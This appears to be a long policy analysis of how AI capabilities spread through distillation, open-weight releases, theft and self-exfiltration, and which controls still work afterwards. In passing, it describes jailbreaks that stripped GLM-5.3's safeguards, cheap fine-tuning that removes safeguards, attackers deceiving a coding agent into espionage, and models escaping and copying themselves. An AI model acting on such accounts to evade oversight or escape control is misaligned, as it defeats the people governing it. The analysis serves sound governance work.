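Chinese companies quite likely distilled American models on a large scale. Three competing US companies reported it separately, and each could examine its own records. They have a commercial interest in restrictions on cheaper rivals, but this gives more reason to doubt their claims about how important distillation was than their claims that it happened.

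The agencies' details should be treated with more caution, because the dates they give cannot all be right. They write that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models they list include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Epoch AI's table dates to August and September 2025, and R1 had come out at the start of that year. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, such as the one DeepSeek released in December 2025.

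The timing of Kimi K3 is also in dispute. Hamit reports that some experts doubted whether Fable could have been the main source of Kimi K3's abilities, because the two models came out so close together. A pseudonymous commentator quoted by NDTV claimed that Moonshot was already testing Kimi K3 internally in April or May, but gave no evidence. The accusation and the objection could both be partly true, since Moonshot could have built most of the model without Fable and used Fable's answers in the final stages of training.

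### How much distillation passes on

Even the White House, in an April memorandum by Kratsios, did not claim that distillation produces an equal model. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports his view that distilled models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) adds that, according to Kratsios, they do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities.

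Kimi K3 came close to the leading closed models on science questions but scored less than half as much as the best US models at building attacks on a browser. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the difference. A distilled model can learn only from the answers its developer collects from the original model. If the original model refuses most requests about hacking, the developer will collect few good examples. Imitation may also work better for answering a question than for a long attack, in which a model has to notice its own mistakes and recover from them.

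Distillation does not permanently limit a model's capabilities, because the developer can go on to train the model in other ways. GLM-5.3 was much closer to the best closed models at hacking than GLM-5.2 had been three months earlier. Nobody outside Z.AI can say how much of the improvement came from American models' answers and how much from the company's own work.

A regulator can check whether a capability is already available by testing the new model, without knowing how much its developer depended on distillation. That dependence matters for predicting how long the next capability will take to spread. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, limiting access to a new American model should lengthen the lag, but the limit will make less difference if they mainly use distillation to save money.

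An access limit meant to slow distillation would have to cover every model with the relevant ability. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but in the same month OpenAI began selling access to GPT-5.5 through its API, and GPT-5.5 is one of the models Z.AI allegedly distilled.

The three agencies advise American companies to look for accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately or operate on an enterprise scale, and to share what they find. They also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. That could make the answers less useful for training, but paying customers suspected by mistake would also get worse answers. The Lawfare columnist doubted that the US government's plans would frighten Chinese laboratories.

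### Deciding that a capability has become general

A capability is general, for the purposes of a particular rule, when the authorities that enforce the rule can no longer keep it from the people the rule is meant to stop. An assessor can start by counting developers, but should rely on test results rather than company announcements and include only developers whose models have shown the capability on the same test, preferably one run by an outside party.

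The developers should also be independent of one another. If six companies all rely on answers from the same few American models, cutting off that supply could slow all six at once, though their existing models would keep their capabilities. An assessor should therefore count every holder to judge what is available today, but only the independent ones to judge who will reach the next level.

Where the developers are matters more than how many there are, because one regulator can give the same order to five companies in its own country, but no regulator can do that for two companies in rival countries unless the governments cooperate. Neither location nor number matters once a single developer releases its weights, since the capability is then available whatever the others do. A slow spread often ends with such a public release, after earlier steps that were mostly hidden.

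Cost determines how many people can use the capability. While every holder keeps its model closed, others must pay to train their own, but once somebody publishes a model, they need only pay to run it. UK AISI calculated that, on hacking tasks both models could solve every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Hardware requirements fall too. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best performance from no more than a year earlier.

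The last consideration is how much skill a user still needs. UK AISI grades its hacking tasks by the experience a human would need to complete them, from a technical background with little knowledge of security to more than ten years in the field. A model's results on these tasks show how much human skill it can replace, but not whether a beginner could get it to do so. Someone with no training might not know what to ask for, or might not notice the model's mistakes. Giving the model to beginners and seeing how far they get would test this directly. In biology, a beginner would also need materials and laboratory practice, so hacking capabilities may spread widely well before comparable capabilities with pathogens do.

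By the end of October 2026, hacking at the level of GLM-5.3 met most of these conditions. At least two American companies and one Chinese company had models at or above that level, and Z.AI had published GLM-5.3's weights. Epoch AI's researchers used the model to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for a competitor of Z.AI, but weak safeguards are common in open-weight models and other researchers can repeat the test.

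On that evidence, a US or British regulator should treat the capability as widely available to people who already know something about computer security and can spend a few thousand dollars. The evidence for complete beginners is weaker, since specialists ran the Firefox test. The regulator should record which level of ability it judged and when. Barry's October estimate put the best closed models six to seven months ahead of GLM-5.3, so their more advanced hacking abilities were not yet widely available, and limits on access to them could still work.

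## Controls that still work once copies are out of the developer's hands

Someone who wants to run a copy of Kimi K3 can ignore its developer, Moonshot, but still depends on other people. They need somewhere to get the file, chips to run it on, and usually software that can act on its answers. If they want to do harm, they also need a network to break into or materials to work with. A government can regulate the people and companies that control each of these, however the copy got out.

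| Control point | What a rule can require | Who gets past it | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Remove dangerous models and check who downloads others | People who use torrents, archives or a friend's copy | The same file reappears elsewhere |
| Cloud providers | Identify customers, keep records and refuse some of them | Anyone with their own chips or a careless provider | Large customers turn out to be fronts for someone else |
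| Chips | License sales and track where chips go | Smugglers and people who already own chips | Inspectors can't find chips that records place at a site |
| Firms that build products | Limit what a model can do without approval, and log its actions | Attackers who build their own tools | A lawful product causes harm that its logs can't explain |
| End users | Refrain from harmful uses or face punishment | People abroad, or whom nobody can identify | Crimes go unsolved |
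| Targets | Screen DNA orders and secure networks | Attackers who find an unprotected supplier or network | Test orders or test attacks succeed |

### Hosting sites

A hosting site can remove a model, block new uploads of the same file, and ask people who they are before they download a model. This last control, known as gating, is often a formality. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) notes that Hugging Face users can often access a gated model by agreeing to share their username and email address with its developer. Some developers ask for more, but they can learn little from an email address about who someone is or what they intend to do.

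Most of the evidence on takedowns comes from image generators. In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight hosting sites for models advertised for uses that the sites prohibit or restrict. They found 23,947, counting each version and copy separately. About three-quarters offered sexual or nude content and more than a third infringed intellectual property, so many of these models would be legal in some countries. They used an AI model to classify the models by their descriptions, which was right about 90% of the time in a sample that experts checked.

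On 23 April 2025 Civitai, which hosted more of these models than any other site, tightened its content rules. The next day a large batch of models from Civitai appeared on CivArchive, a site that indexes models stored elsewhere and publishes no content policy. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that people moved them because of the new rules. Civitai gained 451 harmful models in April and 446 in May, so the rules had little immediate effect there.

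Wang and colleagues report that about 41% of all the models were copies that one site had taken from another, and that about 12% were still available after their original sites had banned them. They describe the 12% as a share of all the models in one place and of those on CivArchive in another, so it could mean about 2,900 models or about 1,000. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a similar episode in which deepfake makers archived more than 5,000 models and uploaded them again to Hugging Face, against its rules. Hugging Face removed some of the violating models, but others stayed up.

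Hosting sites could do more to catch banned files. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that Hugging Face lets users report models but may act only after they do. CivArchive stores most of its files on Hugging Face, and the 3,820 files that Wang and colleagues traced there came from just 424 accounts. Four-fifths of the repositories holding them had no description or an empty one, so a moderator searching descriptions would have missed them. Comparing files with a list of banned ones would catch exact copies, but somebody could avoid a match by altering a file slightly.

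These results may exaggerate how easily a large language model would reappear. Nearly all the image models were small add-ons that adjust a bigger model, and anyone can repost one in minutes. Kimi K3 is a 1.56-terabyte download, so fewer people can store it and fewer sites would host it for free. Still, one well-connected person with a torrent may be enough to spread a large model, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

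Takedowns also do not ensure that a model's rules stay with it. Tse and colleagues point out that when people alter a model and upload the result, the original restrictions on its use do not reliably carry over. A rule could require hosting sites to show the original terms on every version they know about, which would at least inform people who intend to follow them.

### Eight chips to run a model, thousands to train it

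Anyone who has a copy of a model's weights still needs hardware to run it. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a chip designed for AI work), has 141 GB of memory, so it takes eight of them to hold the weights. That leaves 128 GB of working memory, and the model needs more of it as it handles more or longer conversations. Kimi K3 would need twelve H200s just to hold its weights.

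Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. A cluster of that size needs a large building and a great deal of electricity, so officials have a reasonable chance of finding it. Running one copy of a one-terabyte model takes only eight chips, which fit in a single server. To control every machine that could run such a model, a government would have to regulate thousands of universities, hospitals and ordinary companies, most of which would be doing nothing dangerous.

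Running a model on a large scale is easier to control, because serving millions of customers or having thousands of copies work on a problem at once takes far more than eight chips. Barnett notes that some models may become dangerous only when they run with a great deal of computation. If so, they may be practical to run only on large clusters that governments already monitor.

Smaller models weaken even this control. Compression usually means storing each weight less precisely. Halving the space each weight takes shrinks a one-terabyte model to 500 GB, which fits on four accelerators, usually with some loss of quality. Distilling it into a smaller model can save far more. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at half a byte each, takes 13.5 GB and runs on a good laptop.

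Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, points out that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud provider can see their use. No government could monitor every laptop, so hardware controls are useful mainly for abilities that only the largest models have. The controls may not stay useful for long for any particular ability, because Epoch AI found that smaller models catch up quickly.

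### Cloud providers and the US rule of November 2026

Many people who can't afford eight accelerators can rent them. Some cloud companies run a model for their customers, so they can filter requests and look for signs of misuse. Others rent out only the chips. They know who is paying, how many chips the customer uses and for how long, but often not what the customer is running. A rule can require both kinds of company to check their customers' identities, and require those that run the model to act on suspicious requests.

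The most ambitious attempt so far is an interim US rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). For several years, Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips but could apparently rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that demand grew in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where companies built data centres to provide Chinese customers with computing power.

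The rule took effect on 19 November. It requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose parent is headquartered there. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chips' combined power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports TechCrunch's calculation that this equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several linked data centres.

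The Bureau says it wants to prevent both the training and the running of advanced models, but the limit affects training much more. A company could run 93 copies of a one-terabyte model on 750 H200s, or 62 copies of Kimi K3, without exceeding it. But a training run that took 10,000 chips two months would take 750 chips more than two years, even if each chip were just as efficient in the smaller group.

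The rule relies on suppliers to check their customers' customers. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use. This gives suppliers a reason to ask even when they would prefer not to know. The rule can also apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. The operator may need permission to start renting them to a restricted company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

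Data centres that were already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The threat is serious for an operator that needs a steady supply of new American chips, but less so for one that already has all the chips it wants.

The rule may also face legal challenges. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations. The Bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. Yet it maintains that its rules have prohibited some of these arrangements since 2023. Companies that relied on the earlier advice will probably challenge that claim.

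It is too early to know how well the rule works. Even if it works well, it does not cover a criminal in Britain who rents eight chips to run a stolen model, because coverage depends on where customers are based and how much computing power they use. Governments could require cloud companies to check smaller customers too, but the companies would then have to check a great many harmless ones.

### Chips

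A government can also control chips by licensing sales, tracking shipments and requiring buyers to prove where the chips are. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November rule removes an export-control category that an earlier, never-enforced rule created for certain AI model weights. Focusing on chips makes sense for models that are already public, because customs officers can stop shipments of chips but can't stop people from downloading a file.

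Export controls don't stop every shipment. Gomes describes a smuggling network that the US Justice Department broke up in 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, it had moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, using false paperwork to hide where they were going. At around $25,000 each, that would be about 6,400 chips, which is fewer than Barnett's lower figure for training a frontier model but enough to run 800 copies of a one-terabyte model. Smuggling that is tolerable under a control on training can therefore be disastrous when the aim is to stop people from running models.

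Enforcement is also slow. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, was accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Commerce Department agents investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The Commerce Department did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. Any chips that reached China in the meantime could have been running models there for a year or more.

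Better tracking would help officials notice missing chips sooner. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. If a data centre imports 5,000 chips but uses only enough electricity for 1,000, an inspector should visit. Barnett would go further by requiring that new chips work only after their location is verified, and by encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. Renting would make monitoring easier, but small organisations would depend on large cloud companies.

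### Firms that build products on a model

Most people use AI through a product, and the company that builds the product decides what the model can do. *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, gives the example of an AI assistant that proposes deleting an article. The publishing system determines whether the assistant has permission to delete it, whether anyone can restore it, and whether the action is recorded. A rule could require such safeguards, and human approval, for serious actions. These safeguards work equally well with open and closed models, but they won't affect an attacker who builds a tool without them.

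The law also has to decide who is responsible for an altered model. Gomes explains that under the European Union's guidelines, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is significant. Yet Qi and colleagues undermined a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than $0.20. A change that small would not count as significant, but it could matter more to public safety than a large change that improved the model's French.

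Holding companies liable for the products they sell avoids part of this problem, because the liability applies however much computation went into altering the model. Gomes notes that a revised EU directive on product liability covers companies that deploy modified models. This liability gives them a reason to test what they sell, but it is little help against somebody who alters a model for their own use.

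A few companies can supply a large share of a harmful market. Wang and colleagues found two that offered API access to 3,930 of the harmful image models. Ordering those two to stop would cut off many customers who lack the skill or hardware to run the models themselves. It wouldn't affect the 1,102 software projects on GitHub that use such models, at least when people run them on their own machines.

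### Users and the threat of prosecution

Laws against harmful acts such as fraud still apply after a model leaves its developer's control, because these acts are illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI. Police can enforce them against anyone they can identify and arrest. Identifying people is harder with an open-weight model because no provider has logs of what users asked it to do. Tse and colleagues add that people who run a model themselves can remove watermarks, the hidden signals that would show that AI had produced an image or text.

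Investigators can still find people who misuse a released model through their other activities. In May 2024 the US Justice Department announced charges against a Wisconsin man accused of using Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, to make thousands of sexual images of children. The investigation began after Instagram reported his account, so it didn't depend on monitoring the model. Sellers leave more traces than private users because they have to advertise and take payment. Wang and colleagues found one group of 668 models connected to a service that had completed 914 paid commissions for custom models.

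Cases like these show that prosecution is possible, but not how many people it deters. Unenforced rules appear to deter few. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited. Criminals in countries that will not extradite them have even less reason to fear prosecution.

### DNA orders and defended networks

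The last chance to stop a harmful use is at its target or with the supplier of something it requires. Anyone building a virus from its genetic sequence needs DNA, usually ordered from a specialist company. The company can compare the order with known dangerous sequences and ask whether the customer has a legitimate reason for it. These checks work the same way whether the instructions came from a released model, a stolen one or a textbook.

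Tse and colleagues include mandatory DNA screening among the defences that determine how dangerous a model is to a society. Under their framework, the same model could be too dangerous to release in a country with weak defences but acceptable in one with strong defences. That is reasonable for a single country, but published weights are available everywhere, so a developer that publishes them should consider the countries with the weakest screening.

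In 2025 a team led by Microsoft scientists reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of dangerous proteins in ways that existing screening software did not reliably detect. The team then helped improve the software, and detection rates rose considerably. These were computer tests, so they don't show how many of the redesigned proteins would have worked.

A customer could also look for a company that doesn't screen orders, divide an order among several companies, or use a machine that makes DNA in the laboratory. A law can narrow these gaps by covering every supplier and the makers of such machines, and by requiring companies to share information about suspicious orders. Regulators can check compliance by placing harmless test orders that should raise an alarm. If a company fills one without asking questions, regulators can identify the failure in its screening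 before anyone is hurt.

Digital targets are more numerous and harder to protect. Minimum security standards for hospitals and water companies and faster software patching would help against a model like Kimi K3, which threatens poorly defended networks. But a small clinic may not have anyone who can do the work, so requiring these measures by law would achieve little without money or technical help.

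### Which controls hinder a determined attacker

Takedowns, gating, licences and laws requiring protections in commercial products affect people who obey the law, or who would give up if a model were slightly harder to find. They would not stop a small group that wanted to use Kimi K3 to break into companies' networks and demand ransoms. The group could get the weights from a torrent, ignore the licence and build its own tools without the protections.

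The group still needs twelve accelerators. If it rents them, a proper identity check forces it to use a front company or stolen documents, which takes time and creates evidence. If it buys them, it needs about $300,000 before paying for servers. Successful criminals could overcome either obstacle, but each makes the business riskier. The police may later find the group through the ransom payments, and a company with good security may detect the intrusion or keep working backups.

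A hostile state would have less trouble, because it can use its own data centres and protect its hackers from prosecution. Chip controls may limit how many copies of a model it can run at once, but it can reserve its chips for its most important operations. The target's own security is the main control left, and it has to withstand attackers with plenty of time.

Controls that stop only casual users can still be worth having. If teenagers are using an app to make sexual images of their classmates, removing it from popular sites could prevent much of the harm, even if a few people find another copy. The same control may not be enough for a model that helps people make a pathogen, because one person who finds another copy could cause an outbreak. Regulators should judge a control partly by whether the harm depends on how many people misuse the model or on whether anyone does.

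### The dispute over monitoring inference

Some researchers want governments to be able to monitor what people run on AI chips. Barnett would rather prevent anyone from training a catastrophically dangerous model, but he argues that if someone did, governments would need to detect prohibited work, such as weapons development, or verify that chips were running only approved models.

Gomes, who advises a Brazilian regional government, favours monitored chips for a different reason. He sees open-weight models as one of the few ways poorer countries can build their own AI systems. According to research he cites, only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and nine of those offer no advanced AI chips. He argues that restricting the weights would push people towards smuggled hardware, foreign providers and other places where nobody can see what they do. If chips could instead produce reliable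 records of their use (attestation), governments could let the weights circulate and still notice dangerous activity.

One objection to monitoring is that it would reduce privacy. If a hospital's requests were sent to a government or chip company, the hospital would lose a main reason for running a model on its own premises. Governments could also use monitoring to watch journalists and political opponents. Gomes accepts that any such system would need protections for civil liberties.

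Checking only that a chip is running an approved model would reveal much less. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a model that the hospital had adapted to its own work would no longer match the approved one. Regulators would have to approve every adapted version or allow small changes without approval. The second option would also let people remove safeguards, since that takes only a small change. Nobody has yet shown how a chip could reliably distinguish that kind of change from a harmless one.

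Chips already in use may also lack the necessary hardware, and replacing them would be expensive. Gomes's argument about restrictions applies to his own proposal too, because people who don't want to be monitored will look for older or smuggled chips. He quotes Sastry and colleagues, who expected people to evade controls on computing power, especially where the controls severely affected their privacy or their access to AI chips. A monitoring system that reveals more about ordinary users will therefore give more of them a reason to avoid it.

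On present evidence, governments have a good case for requiring cloud companies to identify large customers and record how much computing power they use. This interferes little with privacy and could help investigators after an attack. The case for reading what customers do on rented chips is much weaker, at least until there is a model dangerous enough to justify it. Location checks are a reasonable compromise, since they show where a chip is without revealing what anyone does with it. Barnett warns that more advanced monitoring still exists only as prototypes and would have to withstand attacks by states. Governments that may want it later would have to pay for the research now and build the results into new chips, because tamper-resistant hardware is very hard to add to chips that people already own.

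## Which governance goals are lost and which survive

A single pre-deployment rule usually serves several goals. Legislators may want a licensing law to keep a model away from terrorists, protect people who buy products built on it, and prepare the country for the next model. If the weights get out, the law may fail at the first goal but still serve the second as well as before, so anyone deciding what to keep has to assess each goal separately.

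In the table, "lost" means that no measure a government would plausibly take can still achieve the goal. "Weakened" means that rules can still achieve part of the goal, or all of it with much more effort, and "intact" means that the event makes little difference. The secret-theft column assumes that one foreign state holds the only stolen copy. The proliferation column assumes that developers in several countries have built equally capable models and kept them closed. If one of them publishes its model's weights, the public-release column applies too. The ratings are judgements, and the details of a particular law could move some of them up or down a step.

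| Goal | Public release | Secret theft | Self-exfiltration | Wide proliferation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deny the capability to everyone outside the developer | Lost: anyone can download it | Lost: one outsider has it | Lost: copies run outside the developer's control | Lost: other developers have it |
| Deny it to particular actors | Weakened: only chips, skill and money hold them back | Weakened: fails against the thief but works against others | Weakened: anyone who finds a copy can keep it | Weakened: every developer's government has to cooperate |
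| Recall or repair the model | Lost: copies remain and repairs are optional | Weakened: works only on the developer's servers | Weakened: works only on machines that investigators can find | Weakened: each developer can repair only its own model |
| Keep safeguards on every copy | Lost: holders can remove them | Lost: the thief can remove them | Lost: nobody controls how the copies run | Weakened: users can move to the laxest developer |
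| See how the model is used | Weakened: hosts see their customers, but nobody sees private use | Weakened: the thief's use is hidden | Weakened: escaped copies leave traces only on other people's systems | Weakened: each developer sees only its own users |
| Label its output | Weakened: only lawful services still do it | Weakened: the thief can leave labels off | Weakened: escaped copies may not label anything | Weakened: depends on each country's law |
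| Protect users of lawful products | Intact: sellers keep their duties | Intact: the product is unchanged | Intact: the product is unchanged | Intact: the duties can cover any model |
| Punish and compensate | Weakened: private users leave no logs | Weakened: courts can't reach the thief | Weakened: a copy has no assets, so only the developer can pay | Weakened: some developers are abroad |
| Keep the public informed | Intact: outsiders can study the weights | Weakened: the theft may stay secret | Weakened: nobody knows where all the copies are | Weakened: some developers reveal little |
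| Slow or stop the next, stronger model | Intact, unless the lost model can do AI research | Intact, with the same exception | Intact, with the same exception | Weakened: more developers can build it |
| Reach an international limit | Weakened: if the model is dangerous, the limit must cover small clusters | Weakened: the thief can't prove that it deleted its copy | Weakened: no state can promise to control the copies | Weakened: more states have to agree |

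### Why most goals are weakened rather than lost

A goal that requires keeping a model from every outsider, or controlling every copy, fails as soon as one outsider has the weights. Most goals are less absolute. A rule that keeps a model from nearly all criminals is still useful when one foreign state has the model, and a rule that lets officials see most uses of a model is useful even if some uses stay hidden.

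Seeing how people use a model is a governance goal that can depend heavily on who holds the weights. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent to spy on about thirty organisations, and concluded with high confidence that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, explain that the group persuaded the model it was doing defensive security tests and left an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work to it. Anthropic could notice because the group was using its product. If the group had run its own copy of the model, the victims would probably have been the first with a chance to notice.

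Officials can't see the requests people make to open models, but they can still see some of the results, at least until models' attacks become harder to detect. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 finding by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can also learn from the abuse of closed models what people are probably doing with similar open ones.

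Whether labelling rules survive depends on what the labels are for. A chatbot company can still tell its customers that they are talking to a machine, whichever model it uses, and a regulator can check that it does. But if labels are meant to help the public recognise fakes, partial labelling may do harm. Once most artificial images carry a mark, people may assume that an unmarked one is real, and the people most eager to deceive them will have removed the mark. Tse and colleagues describe techniques for working out which model an altered version came from, including watermarks in the weights. People can defeat these techniques with some effort, but they make anonymous misuse harder.

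Public release can even help keep the public informed. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims about the model and may find faults sooner, though only if enough of them have the skill and time. The public does lose information about how people use the model. The European Union's code of practice requires developers of the riskiest models, including open ones, to track and report serious incidents, and to keep doing so after release. But a developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and it will hear about fewer once other people run the model.

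Protection for users of lawful products survives because the companies selling them are still there, but it needs more attention after a release. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products depend on the same open model, they share its faults and may all fail together. A regulator can require the companies that sell those products to install fixes.

### The next, stronger model

A published model does not give anyone the means to train a better one. People who download it still have to obtain thousands of chips for training, so a government that controlled large training runs before the release can control them just as well afterward. *Self-Destructing Models* (2022) noted that US restrictions on AI chip sales might hinder the training of large models even if they did not stop people from using weights they already had.

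The release does help rivals catch up. A company distilling a closed model has to get past account bans and usage limits, but it can collect as many answers from a published model as its own chips can produce. This mainly helps it reach the published model's level. To go further, it needs more computation or better methods.

A model capable of AI research could provide better training methods. Suppose a government bans training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the next dangerous model would need 10²⁷. If the computation needed falls threefold every year, developers could train that model within the limit after about 2.1 years. If people use copies of a released model to find better training methods, and the requirement then falls ninefold every year, they could do so after about one year.

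The government could try to slow this by restricting research as well as training. Barnett thinks such restrictions are conceivable with human researchers, because relatively few people can advance the frontier, and governments could track and regularly interview them. The restrictions would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. No government can interview everyone who runs a downloaded model, and people who ignored the restrictions would gain on those who obeyed them.

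Barnett argues that such a model could drive rapid progress through inference alone, without large training runs. This probably overstates what people with few chips could do. Researchers have to test a new training method by training a model with it, and a method that works on a small model may work less well on a large one. Someone with eight chips could have a model suggest hundreds of ideas but would struggle to find out which were useful.

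A state with large data centres would not have this difficulty, because it could run thousands of copies of the stolen model and test their best ideas at scale. Theft by such a state may therefore weaken limits on the next model almost as much as a public release would, although it does much less damage to most other goals.

The change from "intact" to "weakened" and eventually "lost" would be gradual. A model that helps engineers write code faster already speeds up research a little, whereas one that could plan and run a whole research programme would make a ban on human research nearly useless. Regulators should test where a model falls in that range before its developer publishes it. Barnett warns that developers may have especially strong incentives to build such models, because the danger of automating AI research is less obvious than the danger of a model that could cause harm directly.

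A commentary in Just Security argues that hardware controls may delay a rival but cannot determine who leads in AI, because open-weight releases and developer networks spread innovation around the world. This is a good reason to doubt controls meant to keep one country permanently ahead, but a weaker objection to controls meant to prevent anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model. Those controls can succeed even if another country leads in everything else.

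### When one foreign state has the weights

As long as a foreign state keeps a stolen model secret, limits on public access still work against fraudsters, ransomware gangs and lone extremists. But rules meant only to keep the model from that state no longer serve a purpose, and some could now do harm. Woodward and Rogoyski report that after the US order to Anthropic in June 2026, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. If a hostile state had already stolen those models, the order would have denied them to allied defenders while the attackers still had them.

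After a model's weights are stolen, a government should consider giving defenders more access to the model, including those in allied countries, while keeping it closed to the general public. An approved user might misuse the model or distil it, but a user of a hosted service does not receive the weights, and the developer can close the account.

Officials will often only suspect a theft. This policy is still sensible if they are wrong, because allied defenders can use the model against other attackers. Abandoning the rules would then be much harder to justify, because the government would have given the model to the public on a mistaken suspicion.

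Rules on a developer's conduct also remain useful after a model is stolen. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term danger comes from how organisations deploy and contain capable models, and that regulators focus too much on the terms of public release. Their main example is the Hugging Face incident. The fact that a foreign state has a stolen model does not justify letting a domestic company test its own models carelessly.

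### One capability or the whole field

A government can permanently lose control of one AI capability without losing control of AI in general. For example, no plausible measure would reverse the spread of hacking at the level of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, but in October 2026 more advanced hacking was not yet widely available. A model that is good at hacking may be little help in making a pathogen, so a regulator could still refuse permission to publish a model that could help with both.

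Barnett points out that some models able to escape, acquire computers and copy themselves might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. The spread of such a model would be a nuisance and a serious warning about the developer's security, but it would not affect most of the goals in the table for other models.

Regulators can find it difficult to tell which capabilities they can no longer restrict, because people can get more out of published weights than the developer's tests revealed. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous ability more in larger models. Regulators should therefore retest important open models when new techniques appear, so that they know what those models can do even though they can't recall them.

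Of all the capabilities a released model might have, skill at AI research is the most likely to make governments lose control of other capabilities too. If the model makes training much cheaper, people may use it to build models with all sorts of abilities that governments still controlled when it was released. The damage from a model that can do a little hacking, by contrast, mostly stays within computer security.

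### An international limit

The international agreement that Barnett considers would let people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. If that assumption is right, releasing a model such as Kimi K3 barely changes the plan.

If a catastrophically dangerous model were released, inspectors would have to monitor small clusters too, possibly including some on military bases. A secret theft of the model's weights might be even more awkward to negotiate over, because the state that has them would not want to admit it and could not prove that it had deleted them.

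Barnett describes a last resort in which states would switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This wouldn't require proof that a model had been deleted, because a model can't run on a chip without power. Countries would lose all the income from those chips, and the inspectors could check only the chips they knew about.

A frightening incident might also make governments more willing to sign a treaty. In the START treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust, and Barnett thinks leaders might accept something similar for AI if they believed it was necessary to avoid a catastrophe. But greater willingness wouldn't make a treaty much easier to verify, because model weights fit on a portable drive, while missiles are large and can be counted.

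Wide proliferation makes international agreement harder. The United States and China currently lead AI development, and they could perhaps reach an agreement and bring in their allies. If several other countries had leading developers, any one of those countries could refuse to join.

### Strong encryption, 1991 to 2000

The US government had a similar experience with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For years the government treated strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Betty Fletcher (1999) quotes a State Department official who explained that the spread of such products would help foreign intelligence targets keep vital information from the United States.

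In June 1991 somebody posted Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program written by the American programmer Philip Zimmermann, on the internet. In *Dubois' correspondence*, Zimmermann's lawyer, Phil Dubois, wrote that the program spread quickly around the world despite measures to prevent its export. The US Customs Service investigated whether Zimmermann had broken the law. He maintained that he had not put the program on the internet. Prosecutors announced on 11 January 1996 that they were dropping the case. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* reports that the prosecutors gave no reasons and warned against reading a policy decision into it, so dropping the case is poor evidence that the government had given up on its export rules.

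Daniel Bernstein challenged the rules in court. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, he had written an encryption program, Snuffle, whose source code (the version that programmers write and read) filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to publish it. He sued in 1995 and won in the district court, and in May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with him by two to one.

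Fletcher, writing for the majority, found that the rules gave officials boundless discretion to refuse a licence. They set no deadline once an application went to the president, and applicants could not ask a court to review the decision. Her opinion also shows how badly the rules fitted their purpose. Bernstein needed a licence to export source code on a floppy disk but not in a printed book. Encryption software could not qualify for an exemption even if it was already available abroad, though ordinary software could.

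Bernstein's victory did not last. According to Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the appeal court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. In 2003, the district court ruled against him because he lacked standing to sue.

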